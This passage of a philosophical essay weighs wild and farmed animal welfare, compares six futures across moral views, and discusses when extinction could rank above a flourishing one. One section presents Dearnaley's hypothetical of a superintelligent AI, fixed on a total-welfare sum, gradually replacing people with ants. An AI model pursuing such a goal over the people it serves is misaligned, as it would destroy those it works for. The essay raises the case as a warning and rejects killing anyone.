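Farmed animals make up a small part of the total once wild animals are counted. Grilo uses an estimate of a quadrillion wild fish, which would together have 14 times as many neurons as all people. He estimates that soil animals, from ants down to microscopic nematode worms, have 253 times as many. If each animal is weighted by the square root of its neuron count, and these animals have a welfare of −0.25, as Grilo guesses, the total welfare of wild fish is −377 times that of humanity, and that of soil animals is about −977,000 times.

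The evidence for these totals is weak. If there are 3.5 trillion fish, as Live Science reports, the figure for fish falls from 377 to about 1.3. The neuron counts for mites, springtails and nematodes are guesses generated by an AI model. One commenter doubted that an animal with about 300 neurons can feel anything, since welfare presumably arises from connections between cells. Grilo gives nematodes at least a 10% chance of sentience, and quotes Kristin Andrews on experiments in which morphine changed how quickly the worms responded to heat. The minus sign is also only Grilo's guess. Still, large totals are hard to avoid altogether. *Longtermism and Animals* (2026) points out that animals' welfare can count for something without counting as much as a person's, and with 10¹⁹ animals, even a very small weight for each produces a large total.

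Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, warns about what a superintelligent AI might do with such a sum. If each of the world's 20 quadrillion ants counted as much as a person, their interests would outweigh humanity's by a factor of a few million. To give cleverer animals more weight, Dearnaley tries the logarithm of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by analogy with how the abilities of artificial neural networks grow with size. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant about 10⁸, which gives them weights of 14 and 8, so the ants' interests still outweigh humanity's by more than a million to one. Even weights proportional to the number of neurons, which make a chicken count for almost nothing, leave the ants ahead by about seven to one.

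The problem gets worse if the AI can choose who exists. The food and space that support one person could support millions of ants, so an AI maximizing the total would gradually replace people with ants, and then ants with something smaller. Dearnaley concludes that the only way to prevent this is to make each animal's weight proportional to the resources it needs. An ant would then count for about a ten-millionth of a person, and all ants together for about 2 billion people. He calls this a "fudge factor" because he chose it for its result, not because it reflects a fact about ants.

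Even with suitable weights, the AI would have to feed predators something other than prey, provide birth control for every species and keep ecosystems stable. Dearnaley thinks a very advanced civilisation might manage that eventually, but that it would be reckless to make it the fixed goal of the first superintelligence. His fallback is for people to *lend* moral weight to animals, so that a kitten counts to the extent that people care what happens to it.

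The warning is a convincing argument against building a powerful system that maximises one sum. Such a system will exploit any error in the weights, and people know least about the weights of tiny animals. Eckerström Liedholm, whose worry about a "tyranny of the tiny" comes from Dearnaley, looks for a middle way in which an AI ignores neither animals nor people. The warning is a weaker argument against using the sum to judge a future, because a judge who gives ants the wrong weight can correct the mistake. Lent weight is also a poor standard for judging. Dearnaley himself observes that it stops at the slaughterhouse door, so animals in a shed that nobody ever sees would count for almost nothing.

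### Six futures in order

The following futures differ only in farming, in the spread of wildlife and in whether people survive:

- **Farming ended.** People flourish and no longer farm animals.
- **Farming kept.** People flourish and factory farms continue.
- **Farming made humane.** People flourish and farm as many animals as now, in lives that are good on balance.
- **Planets seeded.** People flourish and end farming, but fill many other planets with wild animals.
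- **Wildlife left.** People die out and wild animals remain.
- **All life extinct.** Nothing that can feel is left.

The ranks below assume that people are equally well off in every future where they survive, that there are no digital minds, that nobody improves the lives of wild animals, and that Earth has the same wildlife whether or not people survive. The total welfare view uses Rethink Priorities' weights and has two columns, one assuming that wild animals' lives are good and one assuming that they are bad, because the ranking depends heavily on which is true. In both columns, the wild total far outweighs the human one.

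| Future | Human-only | Total welfare, wild lives good | Total welfare, wild lives bad | Suffering-focused | Rights | Species and ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming ended | 1= | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Farming kept | 1= | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Farming made humane | 1= | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Planets seeded | 1= | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Wildlife left | 5= | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5= | 2 |
| All life extinct | 5= | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5= | 6 |

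A human-only view ranks the first four futures equally. Every other view distinguishes among them and ranks ending farming above keeping factory farms. This is the smallest change that counting animals makes to the ranking, and it does not depend on a precise moral weight. Someone who gave chickens a weight of 0.0026 would still prefer the future without factory farms if people were equally happy in both. The weight matters when ending farming would make people worse off, or when the alternative is extinction.

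Humane farming is better than no farming on the total welfare view. If the same animals lived at +0.2 instead of −0.5, they would add about 7.6 billion to total welfare each year, more than all the people do. A rights theorist objects that the farms still use and kill the animals. Humane farming ranks below no farming on the suffering-focused view because even good lives contain some pain.

On the total view, whether wild animals' lives are good or bad affects only which futures rank first and last. If their lives are good, the future in which planets are seeded with life ranks first and the lifeless universe last. If they are bad, those two swap places. The four futures in between keep their order either way because they all contain the same wildlife.

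The rights column is the most open to dispute. Both kinds of extinction rank last there on the assumption that a person or an AI would have to kill people to cause them. Seeded planets rank second because nobody there uses an animal as a means, but a rights theorist who thinks creators owe care to the animals they create would rank them lower. On the view that values species and ecosystems, factory farms rank above humane ones because crowded sheds leave more land for wilderness. The loss of humanity ranks second on this view because people are one species and put pressure on many others. Most conservationists also care about people and would not accept that ranking.

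### When extinction comes out ahead

On some views, the end of all life ranks above a future in which people flourish and treat animals well, a result many readers will find the hardest to accept. This is always the ranking on the strict suffering-focused view, because only a world without feeling has no suffering. It is also the ranking on the total view if wild animals' lives are bad and there are enough of them to outweigh the good lives.

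Factory farming can produce a similar result even if wild animals' lives are neutral. With Rethink Priorities' weights, the future that keeps factory farms then scores −12.4 billion a year, and an empty world scores 0. People who hold the total view and accept those weights must conclude that a future with permanent factory farming is worse than an empty world, though they can also hold that ending factory farming is much better than either. With neuron-based weights and a welfare of −0.5, the future with factory farms scores well above extinction.

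None of these rankings is a reason to kill anyone. A ranking compares outcomes and does not determine which ways of reaching them are acceptable, and someone who acted on a mistaken estimate of wild-animal welfare could never undo the deaths. Still, a view that ranks extinction as the best outcome needs an answer, and people have offered several.

#### Moral uncertainty

Nobody should be certain of any one of these views, but averaging over them may still rank a good human future below an empty world. Suppose someone is 99% sure of the human-only view and gives the other 1% to a total view on which wild fish have −377 times the welfare of humanity, as in Grilo's estimate. If the value of all human lives is 1, a good human future is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (1 − 377), or about −2.8. An empty world is worth 0, so it ranks higher, because the negative value on the total view is large enough to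 outweigh its 1% probability.

Other ways of handling uncertainty work more like a vote in which each view has influence in proportion to its plausibility. The end of all life would then do badly, because it ranks first in two columns but last or joint last in the other four. Ending farming would do best, because it is the only one of the six futures that ranks third or higher in every column.

Doubt about whether wild animals' lives are good or bad also favors ending farming over extinction. If their lives are as likely to be good as to be equally bad, their expected contribution is zero, and the +6.5 billion from people is enough to put ending farming well ahead.

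#### Limits on adding up

Many people reject the idea that enough tiny harms can outweigh a great one. On this view, sparing any number of mites faint discomfort could not justify the loss of one human life, and Dearnaley's ants would not outweigh people through numbers alone.

This works against mites but not against broilers, because a bird that spends its last weeks barely able to stand is seriously harmed however many other birds suffer the same way. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* considers the more extreme view that suffering in different individuals never adds up. If the most intense suffering today is in factory farms and laboratories, that view may at first seem to favour a world without people, which would have neither.

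#### What would happen to the animals without people

The ranking of the future with only wildlife assumes, probably falsely, that the number of wild animals would stay the same without people. *Human extinction's impact* cites a very cautious estimate by Brian Tomasik that humanity has reduced wild-animal numbers by perhaps 5% or 10%. If the total welfare of wild fish is −377 times that of humanity, 5% more fish would add harm equal to about 19 times humanity's total welfare. On those figures, even a world with factory farms would rank above one without people. Other evidence suggests that fishing may have increased the number of fish, which would reverse the conclusion.

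The same essay notes that Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Another species could build a technological civilisation in that time, and it might also farm animals or spread them to other planets. Human extinction would therefore end today's farms but might not end animal farming permanently.

#### A bargain between views

Tomasik thinks that colonising space will probably increase suffering, but in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay he argues against fighting its supporters. He expects somebody to go ahead whatever the opponents do. He would rather offer to accept colonisation in return for strong precautions against suffering. He compares this with repeated games in which two players can cooperate or cheat, and the most successful strategies involve never cheating first.

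To illustrate with invented numbers, a 1% chance of preventing all future suffering prevents 1% of it on average, while a 50% chance of preventing a tenth prevents 5%. The more modest goal would also require little sacrifice as a moral trade. Someone who values only human welfare loses nothing if people are just as happy without farms or planets seeded with life, though a person who values ecosystems above all and wants life on as many worlds as possible would have to give something up.

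#### People or AIs who might help

Only people, or AI systems they leave behind, could improve the lives of wild animals on purpose. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that helping people does more for the long-term future than helping animals, because people go on to help others and animals do not. O'Brien replies that abolishing factory farming would also have lasting effects, but Beckstead's premise gives animal advocates a reason to want humanity to survive. Rowe (2020) argues in *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* that, for people who add up welfare across the very long term, most of the value of preventing extinction lies either in future animal lives or in people's ability to reduce wild animals' suffering.

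If the wild total is as large as Grilo's estimate, reducing the suffering of wild fish by 1% would do nearly four times as much good as all human lives contain. But people could also add to wild suffering by seeding other planets with life. A 10% chance that they halve wild suffering on Earth has an expected benefit equal to 5% of the wild total, and a 5% chance that they seed one planet like Earth would cancel it. If they would seed a hundred such planets, a chance of one in 2,000 would cancel it. For someone who thinks wild lives are bad, the case for human survival therefore depends on whether people can be expected to prevent more wild suffering on Earth than they create elsewhere.

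On a strict suffering-focused view, no amount of help could make a living world better than an empty one. Someone who gives any weight to happiness can answer that a world where people and animals live well contains happiness that an empty one lacks.
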